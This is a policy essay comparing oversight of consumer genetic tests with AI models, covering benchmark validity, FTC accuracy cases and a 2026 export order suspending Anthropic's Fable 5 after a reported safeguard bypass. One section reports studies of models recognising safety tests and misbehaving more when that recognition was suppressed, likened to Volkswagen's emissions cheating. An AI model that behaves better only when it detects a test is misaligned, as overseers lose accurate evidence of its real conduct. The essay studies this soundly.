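A negative result can mislead too, even when the laboratory makes no mistake. Scientists already knew of more than 1,000 harmful BRCA variants when 23andMe launched its three-variant report. Desai, Barrows and colleagues used full sequencing of the BRCA genes in 348,692 patients with breast or ovarian cancer to estimate what such a report would miss. The three variants made up 90% of the harmful BRCA variants in patients who reported only Ashkenazi ancestry, 70% in those with partial Ashkenazi ancestry, and under 10% in the Asian, Black, Hispanic and White groups. Across all the patients, sequencing found more than 2,400 other distinct harmful variants.

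The researchers also had data on 7,636 people who had sought testing themselves and reported no personal or family history of cancer, a closer match to ordinary customers. Of these, 64 had a harmful BRCA variant and 19 had one of the three. A perfect three-variant test would therefore have given negative results to 7,617 people, including 45 carriers. The company could say that 99.4% of its negative results were correct, though the test would have missed 70% of the carriers. The first percentage is high only because few people carry a harmful BRCA variant. For a woman with no Ashkenazi ancestry, a negative result reduces the chance that she is a carrier by less than a tenth.

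The danger is that a patient skips a test she needs because of her consumer result. *Direct-to-consumer genetic testing* (Horton, Crawford and colleagues, 2019), guidance published in the BMJ, advises doctors to refer patients who qualify to a genetics clinic, whatever their consumer test showed.

### What a benchmark score measures

The closest equivalent to an accuracy test for an AI model is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a method for scoring the answers. The three kinds of validity used for genetic tests apply fairly well to AI models. A benchmark can be judged on whether its score correctly records how the model does on the tasks, and on whether the tasks measure the ability or behaviour the benchmark is named for. Whether people benefit from using the model is a separate question, as it is for a genetic test.

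Many benchmarks come with little evidence that they measure what they claim to. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Only 53% of the articles offered such evidence, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. One of the paper's examples is AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score does not show that a model can handle awkward ones.

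That review covered work up to 2024 and relied on what researchers wrote about their benchmarks. For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), a different team from the BRCA researchers, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. If two benchmarks both measure bias, they should rank the models similarly. Reasoning benchmarks usually agreed with each other, as did knowledge benchmarks. Benchmarks of bias, of refusing harmful requests and of detecting unsafe content often disagreed with others of the same type, and for many pairs a model's rank on one did little or nothing to predict its rank on the other. The researchers acknowledge that this may be because "safety" covers several unrelated things. Even so, if a regulator required a good safety score, different models would pass depending on the benchmark it chose.

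Their clearest example is BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark. One item states that Maria and John often go to the gym and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to their rankings on other bias benchmarks. Companies often publish BBQ accuracy as the only bias result for a new model, which makes it something like the "increased risk" label on N372H, where a correct reading was given the wrong meaning.

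The share of a chatbot's warnings that are right also depends on the base rate, which is how common the condition is among the cases it classifies. Suppose a benchmark contains 1,000 photographs of moles, half of them melanomas, and a chatbot classifies 90% of each kind correctly. Nine out of ten of its warnings are right. If only one in 1,000 of the moles people photograph at home is a melanoma, then in 100,000 such photographs the chatbot, with the same accuracy, flags 90 of the 100 melanomas and 9,990 harmless moles. Fewer than one warning in 100 is right, because melanomas are much rarer in these photographs than in the benchmark.

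Unlike a DNA chip, an AI model can also memorise benchmark questions that appeared in its training data. Testers now keep more of their questions secret. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models independently, said in October that 60% of its main index was now based on private questions or withheld answers.

Measuring benefit requires a trial with real users, because much depends on how people use the answers. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, ran one in early 2025. It had 16 experienced programmers work through 246 tasks and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer when allowed to use AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster. The models in that trial are long out of date, so the result is no guide to current tools. This is a difficulty for regulators, because a developer may replace its model several times during a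 three-year trial, whereas the risk from a BRCA variant stays the same.

### Average and consistent correctness

Analytical validity includes repeatability: a laboratory that tests the same sample twice should get the same result. A chatbot can answer the same question differently on each attempt, and a single average hides this. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) built a benchmark to expose this inconsistency. It has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, in 136 groups of four close variants. The team collected six answers to each question from 18 models and used them to calculate how often a model would answer every variant in a group correctly on all four tries, which requires 16 correct answers out of 16.

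OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was correct 97.8% of the time on a single try and got 92.4% of the groups entirely right. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was correct 91.2% of the time on a single try and got 63.0% of the groups entirely right. About four points of its shortfall came from refusals, which the team counted as failures. The gap between the two models was less than seven points on the usual measure and 29 points on the stricter one.

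If its errors had fallen at random, GPT-6.2 Astra, which was right 97.8% of the time, would have given 16 correct answers in a row only about 70% of the time. It did much better because its errors were concentrated in a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model failed on every try, and half from questions it sometimes answered correctly. A regulator can find the constant errors by asking each question once, as it would find a variant that a chip misreads in everybody, but it has to ask repeatedly to find the intermittent ones.

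These percentages do not estimate how often models fail in everyday use, because the team kept only questions that at least one model had already answered incorrectly. Individual volunteers answered 91% of the original questions correctly, a lower share than the best models did.

### Knowing when not to answer

Thermo Fisher's software improved its results by declining to answer in some cases, and language models can do the same. Artificial Analysis tests models with difficult factual questions across many subjects. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, although only one model answered more questions correctly. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 11% for Google's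 Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon.

A low hallucination rate does not mean that a model's answers are more trustworthy. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which introduced the test, reports figures for two older models that show why. GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it answered about 49% of all the questions wrongly. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16% correctly and had a rate of 26%, so it answered about 22% wrongly. The models differed mainly in how often they answered. When they did answer, GPT-5 was right about 44% of the time and Claude 4.5 Haiku about 42%.

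The share of a model's answers that are right is the counterpart of a genetic test's positive predictive value, and users need to know it. A regulator could ask developers to publish this figure by subject, together with how often the model declines to answer. Developers can easily improve either figure alone at the expense of the other, since a model that answers only when its confidence is high will be right nearly every time but of little use.

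### Failures too rare to find

If testers put 3,000 questions to a model and find no dangerous answers, they can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about one in 1,000. At a rate of one in 1,000, they would still have about a 5% chance of finding no failures (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Statisticians call this the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at roughly 3 ÷ *n* after *n* trials without a failure.

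A failure rate of one in 1,000 may be good enough for a clinic with 500 patients. But a popular chatbot might have 100 million conversations in a short time, and the same rate would mean 100,000 failures. To show that there would be fewer than 100, testers would need about three million trials without a failure, and a person or program would have to grade every answer correctly. The calculation also assumes that the test questions are a random sample of what users will ask, which doesn't hold when people deliberately look for questions that make the model misbehave.

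Genetic tests also make rare errors, but reviewers can look for them deliberately. If only one person in 10,000 carries a variant, the company can test stored samples from known carriers instead of testing 10,000 strangers to find one. AI testers similarly try to provoke failures, a practice called red-teaming, and find many problems that random questions would miss. But they can only look for failures they have thought of. A clean result therefore doesn't rule out other failures, just as a negative result from a test for three BRCA variants doesn't rule out other variants. Geneticists at least had a list of the variants that test left out, while AI testers have no such list of failures.

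### Answers with no answer key

Weedon and colleagues could count a chip's errors because sequencing gave them the right answer for every variant. Benchmark designers prefer questions with known answers, and 81% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review scored at least some answers by whether they exactly matched a reference. But much of what people ask a chatbot has no reference answer. A woman who has just learned that she carries a BRCA variant might ask for help writing to her sister about it. Many different letters would be good, and a letter with every fact correct could still frighten the sister out of seeing a doctor.

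Developers can pay people to grade such answers, but this is slow and the graders disagree. A common alternative is to use another language model as the judge. Desai, Truong and colleagues found that sharing this grading method was a much better predictor of whether two benchmarks ranked models alike than claiming to measure the same thing. These benchmarks may partly measure the judge's preferences. A laboratory would have a similar problem if it checked one chip against another with the same flaw.

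Judges are more reliable when they have something to check answers against. Kelly and colleagues gave theirs a reference answer or a marking scheme for every question, and a later audit of the answers marked wrong flagged only 3% as possibly right or defensible. For the letter to the sister, a regulator could write a partial scheme: the letter must state correctly what the result means, must not tell the sister that she has the variant, and must suggest where she can get tested. This would catch the worst letters but would not rank the good ones.

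### Models that recognise a test

A DNA chip reacts the same way to a regulator's sample as to a customer's. But laboratory staff could take special care with the regulator's sample, so US law requires laboratories to handle the samples used to check their work exactly as they handle patients' samples. An AI model, unlike a chip, may itself be able to distinguish a regulator's test from ordinary use.

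In 2025 Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to identify which came from tests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then a leading model, scored an AUC of 0.83, against 0.92 for human judges. That September, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said during safety tests that it thought it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that recognition, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, a review by a large panel of experts, concluded that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

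Training may have rewarded a model for behaving well in situations that resemble tests, which can distort its test results even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone. A regulator would be misled just as regulators were when Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect an emissions test and run cleaner until it ended. Researchers uncovered that by measuring the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads. Testers of AI models can likewise build tests from real conversations, with the users' permission and their names removed, and check whether the model's behaviour changes when the signs of a test are gone.

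## Enforcement against false accuracy claims

A company can break the law by overstating how well its product works, even if no regulator has to review the product. In the United States, the FTC enforces this rule under the Federal Trade Commission Act. Sellers don't need permission to advertise, but before they make a factual claim they must have adequate evidence for it, known legally as substantiation.

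The FTC can win a case by showing that the seller had no good reason to believe a claim. It does not have to prove the claim false, which makes a case much easier to bring. Staff ask what a reasonable customer would take the advertisement to mean, including anything it implies, and then examine the seller's evidence. A seller who claims a level of proof, for example by calling a product "clinically proven", must have at least that level. Otherwise, the evidence required depends largely on what experts in the field would expect and how much harm a false claim could do.

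The FTC requires health claims to be backed by "competent and reliable scientific evidence", meaning research done objectively by qualified people using methods accepted in their field. For claims that a product treats a disease, it usually expects a randomised controlled trial, in which people are randomly assigned to receive the product or not.

### Two undercover investigations

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, twice checked genetic testing companies by posing as customers. The first time, it bought 14 tests, at $89 to $395 each, from four websites that promised diet and lifestyle advice based on a customer's genes. Twelve of the DNA samples came from a nine-month-old girl and two from a 48-year-old man, but investigators submitted them with questionnaires describing 14 invented adults. They also submitted samples from a dog and a cat, but the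 laboratories returned those.

*Nutrigenetic Testing* (Kutz, 2006), the GAO's testimony to a Senate committee, reported that three of the sites based their advice on the questionnaires and not the DNA. Nine of the invented customers on those sites had the girl's DNA, yet they received different advice. The sites told supposed smokers to stop and supposed non-smokers to keep avoiding cigarettes. One site recommended "personalised" supplements costing about $1,200 a year, which the GAO's experts considered much the same as a $35 supply of multivitamins. The same site reported a variant in one of the girl's two samples but not in the other. All 14 reports predicted disease risks, although every site had a disclaimer that its test was not for diagnosis or did not detect inherited disorders.

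The GAO's second investigation, from June 2009 to June 2010, covered companies with better reputations. It bought ten tests from each of four companies, at $299 to $999 a test. Five volunteers each sent every company two samples, one with their true details and one with a false age, ethnicity and medical history. The GAO did not name the companies, but a congressional hearing identified them as 23andMe, deCODEme, Pathway Genomics and Navigenics, according to 23andMe's *GAO Studies Science Non-Scientifically* (2010).

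Kutz (2010), in *Direct-To-Consumer Genetic Tests*, compared the predictions for 15 diseases. Even with the volunteers' true details, the companies contradicted one another on 9 to 12 of the 15 diseases for each person. That makes 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. Some of the contradictions covered the whole range of possible answers:

| Volunteer and disease | 23andMe | deCODEme | Pathway Genomics | Navigenics |
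|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 37: leukaemia | Above average | Below average | Average | Not tested |
| Woman, 41: restless legs syndrome | Below average | Above average | Not tested | Average |
| Man, 48: prostate cancer | Average | Average | Below average | Above average |
| Man, 48: high blood pressure | Average | Below average | Above average | Not tested |

For prostate cancer, 23andMe looked at 5 variants and Navigenics at 18, which explains part of the disagreement. Another problem was that most of the underlying studies covered people of European ancestry. Pathway gave a supposedly African American customer results for only 3 of the 15 diseases and had not warned him before he paid.

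Staff made stronger claims by telephone than the companies made in writing. Kutz reported that when a caller asked whether an above-average result meant she would definitely get breast cancer, a Navigenics representative answered that she would be "in the high risk of pretty much getting it". Another representative described the tests as "diagnostic", which the company's website denied. Staff at Pathway and Navigenics told a woman that she could have her fiancé tested without his knowledge, although both companies' websites required consent. The GAO also contacted 11 other sellers and found deceptive or questionable marketing at 10 of the 15 companies in total. A salesman for one of them, a supplement company, falsely claimed that the swimmer Michael Phelps used its products and suggested that a customer could stop taking his cholesterol medicine.

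23andMe called the GAO's investigation unscientific, with some justification. The GAO used five volunteers and acknowledged that the study was not rigorous. One volunteer had worn a pacemaker for 13 years to treat atrial fibrillation, and two companies rated his risk of that condition below average. His case proves little, because some people at low genetic risk still fall ill. 23andMe also noted that two respected calculators of heart disease risk, both partly funded by the government, produced different results.

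The contradictions between companies' results still mattered to customers. A man who paid hundreds of dollars to learn his risk of prostate cancer had no way of knowing that a competitor would have told him the opposite, and the advertising didn't mention it. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Direct-to-Consumer Genetic Testing and the Consequences to the Public Health* (2013), the record of the 2010 hearing, includes 23andMe's slogan "Take charge of your health" and deCODEme's "Your genes are a roadmap to better health". Slogans this vague are hard to prosecute because they make no measurable claims.

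### The FTC's genetics cases

The GAO cannot punish companies, so it referred all 15 to the FDA and the FTC. The FTC brought its first case against sellers of personalised genetic products three and a half years later, in January 2014. GeneLink and its former subsidiary foru sold supplements and a skin serum that they said were matched to each customer's DNA. Each product cost more than $100 a month. According to the FTC, their marketing claimed that the supplements made up for genetic disadvantages and could treat diabetes, heart disease and insomnia.

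Ramirez and Brill (2014) wrote in *Statement of Chairwoman Edith Ramirez and Commissioner Julie Brill* that the companies did not have one valid randomised trial of their products. The settlement barred the companies from making disease claims without at least two such trials. To claim that a product worked for people with a certain genetic variant, they had to test it on people with that variant.

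Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen agreed that the companies had broken the law but thought that requiring two trials was excessive. She feared that other advertisers would drop well-supported claims and that consumers would lose useful information. Ramirez and Brill replied that the FTC decides case by case how much evidence to require, and that sellers could still describe early findings if they qualified them properly. Their argument is the stronger one when a supplement is claimed to treat diabetes. Ohlhausen's worry would carry more weight for AI models, because developers may replace a model before two trials could finish.

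The 2023 case against 1Health, formerly Vitagene, concerned privacy promises, not accuracy. The company had advertised "rock-solid security", but the FTC alleged that it kept unencrypted health and genetic data in storage that anyone could open and that it had received at least three warnings over two years. The company had to pay $75,000 for refunds and tell its laboratories to destroy DNA samples they had held for more than 180 days. Gizmodo's *Genetic Testing Company Must Issue Refunds After Security Breach Disaster* reported that almost $50,000 went to 2,432 customers, about $20 each.

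In November 2023 the FTC and California settled a case against CRI Genetics. The company had claimed that its ancestry reports were more accurate than those of its larger rivals, and that they were more than 90% accurate in showing where and when a customer's ancestors had lived. The regulators alleged that CRI could not support these claims, that it had falsely described its matching method as patented, and that it had used fake reviews. CRI agreed to pay a $700,000 civil penalty and to stop making such claims without evidence. Consumer protection law therefore applied to ancestry reports, which medical device law does not cover.

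### Accuracy claims for AI products

The FTC has applied the same rule to AI without new legislation. Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. In April 2025, the FTC alleged that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content. The company had trained or adjusted the underlying model to classify academic writing, but its customers mostly submitted marketing copy, according to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025). An accuracy figure for one kind of text therefore did not support a claim about another, just as GeneLink could not rely on trials in people without the relevant variant.

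An FTC official said that the tool did no better than a coin toss. That comparison is fair only if the 53% figure measures accuracy on both human and machine writing. The agency's analysis describes it as the rate for AI-generated text. A detector that caught 53% of such text and almost never flagged human writing would do much better than chance. Enforcers and sellers both need to specify which error rate they mean.

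The order became final on 28 August 2025 (Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*). It bars Workado from making claims about effectiveness without adequate evidence. The company must also describe that evidence on its website within a day of making a claim, so that customers and competitors can look for weaknesses. The standard for adequate evidence about AI is still unsettled. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) predicts that companies will need information about how a model was tested and how it was trained.

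In December 2024, the FTC brought a complaint against IntelliVision, which makes face-recognition software for home security systems. The company had claimed that its software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, was trained on millions of faces and had "zero gender or racial bias". The FTC alleged that the company had trained it on images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of those images. Ferguson (2024) noted in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that the software did not rank among the best hundred algorithms in NIST's tests. Its error rates also differed substantially by sex and race. According to the FTC, the final order prohibits the company from making claims about accuracy or bias without competent and reliable testing.

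Ferguson did not want the FTC to decide what "bias" means, since people reasonably disagree about it. But IntelliVision had used the word without defining it, so in his view the company needed evidence for every meaning a reasonable customer might give it, including equal error rates for all groups. This principle could matter for frontier models. Suppose a developer advertises that its chatbot scored 95% on a medical benchmark. If reasonable customers take this to mean that 95% of the answers they get will be right, the developer needs evidence for that claim beyond the benchmark score.

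Regulators can also challenge claims that a product matches a professional. DoNotPay called its chatbot "the world's first robot lawyer", and the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay paid $193,000 to settle.

### The Rytr reversal

The FTC has been less willing to act against AI products whose developers have not made false claims. In 2024 it brought a case against Rytr, whose writing service could produce customer reviews from a few details. Some subscribers had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews. The settlement banned Rytr from offering any service for writing reviews.

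Ferguson voted against the FTC's settlement with Rytr as a commissioner. A year later, as chairman, he and a new commissioner, Mark Meador, cancelled it. The main reason given in the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* is that the original complaint never alleged that anyone had published a false review, or that Rytr knew of one. Ferguson had argued that the earlier theory would also make the makers of pencils and typewriters liable. The commission's standard is demanding, since few customers have an honest use for a thousand reviews. But the commission also said that it would continue to pursue companies that deceive people about what their AI can do, and it cited the DoNotPay case as an example.

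Lawyers therefore expected a narrower approach in 2026. Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) describes the FTC shifting its focus from tools that people might misuse to the misuse itself, such as publishing fake reviews. Enforcement against false accuracy claims is largely unaffected. The FTC brought the GeneLink, IntelliVision and Workado cases under three presidents, and Ferguson voted for the IntelliVision settlement before he became chairman.

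### How much this can do for AI models

Rules against false claims are easier to apply to AI than device law is, because they do not depend on a product's intended use. Enforcement works best against specific numbers, such as Workado's claim of 98% accuracy. A developer can avoid most of the risk of enforcement by making no measurable promises, as the early genetics companies did with their slogans. The man who photographs his mole may get a wrong answer from a chatbot, but he has no false claim to complain about if its maker never said it could recognise cancer.

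The FTC can also act against unfair practices, even when they involve no false statement. It must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. After the Rytr decision, the FTC will want evidence of harm to consumers before using this power, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*. For a new model, that evidence may not exist until people have been hurt.

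The penalties are a weak deterrent, and a company with large sales could reasonably treat its first settlement as a business expense. GeneLink, IntelliVision and Workado paid nothing under their settlements. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ended its quickest way of getting refunds through the courts. CRI did pay a penalty, but in a joint case with California, whose own law allows fines for a first offence. Federal fines become a serious threat only once a company is under an order, when each further violation can cost up to $53,088 (the FTC's 2025 figure).

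Slow enforcement is easier to remedy, because regulators could repeat undercover tests on every major new model. At the prices the GAO reported, its 14 tests in 2006 cost about $1,200 to $5,500, and its 40 tests in 2010 cost $12,000 to $40,000, not counting staff time. AI testers would need only ordinary subscriptions, which would also give them the version customers use rather than one the developer had prepared for inspection. Testers could describe the same kidney patient to four chatbots, change her stated age or ethnicity, and have doctors grade the answers. A few thousand questions would miss rare failures but expose contradictions as common as those in the 2010 tests.

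Investigators could also ask each chatbot how far a patient should trust it. Many users will ask this, and the reply influences them just as the Navigenics representative's answer influenced her caller. A company that denies responsibility for such replies may not succeed. Air Canada tried that defence, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for what its website chatbot had told a passenger about fares.

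Publishing the results would help customers choose and would embarrass the developers of the worst-performing models. But it would not give the FTC a deception case against a developer that had made no accuracy claims, however badly its model performed. The government would need authority to regulate the product itself to take that model off the market.

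## Orders to withdraw a product already on sale

The FDA had the authority to order genetic tests withdrawn from sale, and it used that authority against 23andMe in November 2013. No US agency had similar authority over AI models in June 2026, so the Commerce Department used export control law to stop Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both agencies acted against products that people were already paying for, and neither named anyone the products had harmed.

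### The FDA's letter to 23andMe

The FDA's *Warning Letter* (2013), dated 22 November, began by citing 23andMe's website, which advertised health reports on 254 diseases and conditions as a "first step in prevention". The FDA had not cleared or approved the service for any of them.

The agency worried most about the BRCA and drug-response reports. It feared that a false positive for BRCA could lead to needless surgery and that a false negative could falsely reassure a customer. The drug-response reports covered warfarin, a blood thinner whose dose doctors adjust using regular blood tests. A customer who changed her own dose because of a wrong result could suffer a clot or a serious bleed.

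The FDA objected that 23andMe had been selling the service for more than five years without showing that it worked. The agency did not allege that any particular report was wrong or that any customer had been harmed. Device law requires the company to show that its product works, so the FDA did not need to find an injured customer before acting.

Most of the letter describes how long the FDA had waited. Since July 2009 its staff had held more than 14 meetings with 23andMe and exchanged hundreds of emails, advising the company on study design, statistics and routes to market. In July and September 2012 the company submitted 510(k) applications for several of the uses. The FDA asked for more information, did not get it, and treated both applications as withdrawn. In January 2013 the company wrote that it was finishing some studies and planning others. The FDA heard nothing from 23andMe after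 May, then learned that it was running television commercials and advertising more uses.

The FDA told 23andMe to stop marketing the service immediately and not to resume without authorisation. It gave the company 15 working days to reply with its corrective steps and a timetable. A warning letter itself carries no penalty, but the agency threatened seizure, an injunction and fines if the company did not act.

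23andMe stopped providing health reports to new customers on 5 December. People who had bought a kit before the date of the letter kept their reports. Ancestry reports and raw data stayed on sale, so a new customer could still download the chip's readings of her BRCA variants, without the company's explanation of them. The FDA closed the warning letter in March 2014, but the first health reports, on carrier status, did not return until 21 October 2015, more than 22 months after the company withdrew them.

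### The directive to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards to block such work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations to use in defending their own systems.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding during a White House call on another subject, and officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White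 House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

There are conflicting accounts of the next day. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call giving the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a threat the caller did not explain. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the administration, said Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026)).

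Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's written order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. According to a Bloomberg story published by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the order required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any "foreign person" in the United States. The requirement covered some of Anthropic's own staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone.

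The order therefore matched the danger poorly. It did not restrict American citizens, although an American criminal could have exploited the same weakness. If Anthropic had been able to check users' citizenship, that criminal would have kept access to Fable 5 while a British hospital testing its own network lost it.

### Whether a chatbot's answer is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. The department does not have to consult the public first, as it normally would for a general rule. It has often used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the method familiar but this order's breadth unprecedented.

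The regulation that Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence uses in specified countries, including China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that he applied the restriction to foreigners of every nationality and identified no military-intelligence use. He also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology.

Lawyers disagreed about whether using a model over the internet is an export. The user sends a question and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the company's computers. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend those rules to foreign remote access. The bill would have had little purpose if existing law already covered such access.

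The department could reply that a foreign developer can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on huge numbers of the first model's answers. Harvard Law Review finds this unpersuasive because the export rules exclude compiled software from the same restriction on releases to foreigners within the United States, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the original code from it.

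Rozenshtein, writing before the text of the order came out, thought its legal basis was at least plausible. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground". The Next Web (2026) reported that a customer, Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court on 23 June to cancel the order. Challengers start at a disadvantage, because Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 export control law from the ordinary court review of agency actions. They can still argue that an order is unconstitutional or exceeds the department's powers.

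### What Anthropic and the government disputed

Anthropic argued that the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), all eight of the other models the company tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the most worrying result in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding. It had also shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending a system normally ask.

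The administration did not publish a technical reply. Sacks maintained that the bypass could produce a working cyber weapon, and unnamed officials criticised the company's attitude. One source told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the warning seriously and moved to fix the flaw or pause access. A regulator can reasonably consider how a company responds to a warning, and the FDA also complained of 23andMe's silence. But the FDA gave the dates of its letters and of the company's replies, so 23andMe could have disputed them one by one, whereas Anthropic had only anonymous remarks and social media posts to answer.

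The underlying disagreement was about what should trigger a restriction. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two approaches. A government can restrict only models that add materially to what an adversary can already do, or it can restrict any model with a sensitive ability, even if other models have it too. Anthropic's defence works only under the first approach. The second is easier to administer, because officials need not track every other model, but it could cover nearly every frontier model. The administration seemed to apply neither consistently. An official told Axios that other models were not a national security threat because they fell short of Mythos, yet Anthropic's evidence indicated that those models easily had the abilities described in Amazon's report.

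### The return of the models

Lutnick's letter explained how to apply for a licence, but Anthropic regained permission to supply the models through negotiation. Its engineers flew to Washington that weekend, and by Tuesday the talks had stalled. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that on 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies. He reserved the right to change that list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

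He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of attempts. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

Lutnick's conditions went well beyond that repair. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on standards and releases for "Mythos, Fable, and future models", as quoted in AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*. An order about a flaw in one product thus gave officials a say in products that did not yet exist. The FDA got no comparable promise from 23andMe.

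### The two orders compared

| | FDA letter to 23andMe | Commerce directive to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Notice given | More than four years of discussions | Hours |
| Published reasons | Set out in the letter | None; the text came out through the press |
| Legal basis | Device law, which requires evidence before sale | Export control law, which restricts foreign access |
| Evidence demanded | Studies of accuracy and labelling | None specified |
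| Route back | FDA authorisation | A licence application on paper, negotiation in practice |
| Duration | More than 22 months for the first health reports | 18 days |

Anthropic's restrictions were much shorter than 23andMe's, which lasted 22 months. A Commerce Department spokesman told Semafor that the government had dealt with its concerns about Anthropic in "just two weeks". But 23andMe knew throughout what kind of evidence it lacked, while Anthropic could not be sure what would end the restrictions, because officials described the goal in different ways. Sacks spoke of fixing the bypass. Another official told Axios on the day of the order that the models had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own defences, which Anthropic could not do for it (Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026)). Herrera and Nolan summarise press accounts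 in which officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts doubt any developer can build.

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions. Among other things, they asked when officials had first raised their concern with the company, whether the company had had a chance to fix the problem, what evidence the Commerce Department had relied on, and what would persuade it to lift the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). In the 23andMe case, anyone could have found the answers to these questions in the FDA's letter. Bailey complained in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (2026) that in mid-July, two weeks after the controls ended, there was still no official notice of what had triggered them or why they had been lifted.

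The FDA's handling had faults too. Its letter set no minimum accuracy for BRCA reports, so other companies could not have learned from it what standard to meet. And if a false BRCA result could lead a healthy woman to have surgery, as the agency warned, the FDA should not have let the reports stay on sale through more than four years of meetings.

### The case for speed and secrecy

A quick withdrawal order is easier to justify for AI models than for genetic tests. A woman with a false BRCA result will usually wait weeks for an operation, and a clinic can retest her in that time. Someone who learns how to get around a model's safeguards can use the method the same day against people who have never used the model, and can post it online. Hoefer notes that a government cannot take back a dangerous capability once it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late. In *Two Export-Control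 Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Dilyn Loveless, an export lawyer, similarly argues for stopping access first and debating the technical merits afterwards.

Some secrecy is also sensible, because a published description of the bypass would have shown people how to use it until Anthropic fixed it. For the same reason, security researchers usually report a flaw privately to the software's maker, allow time for a repair (90 days is common), and then publish.

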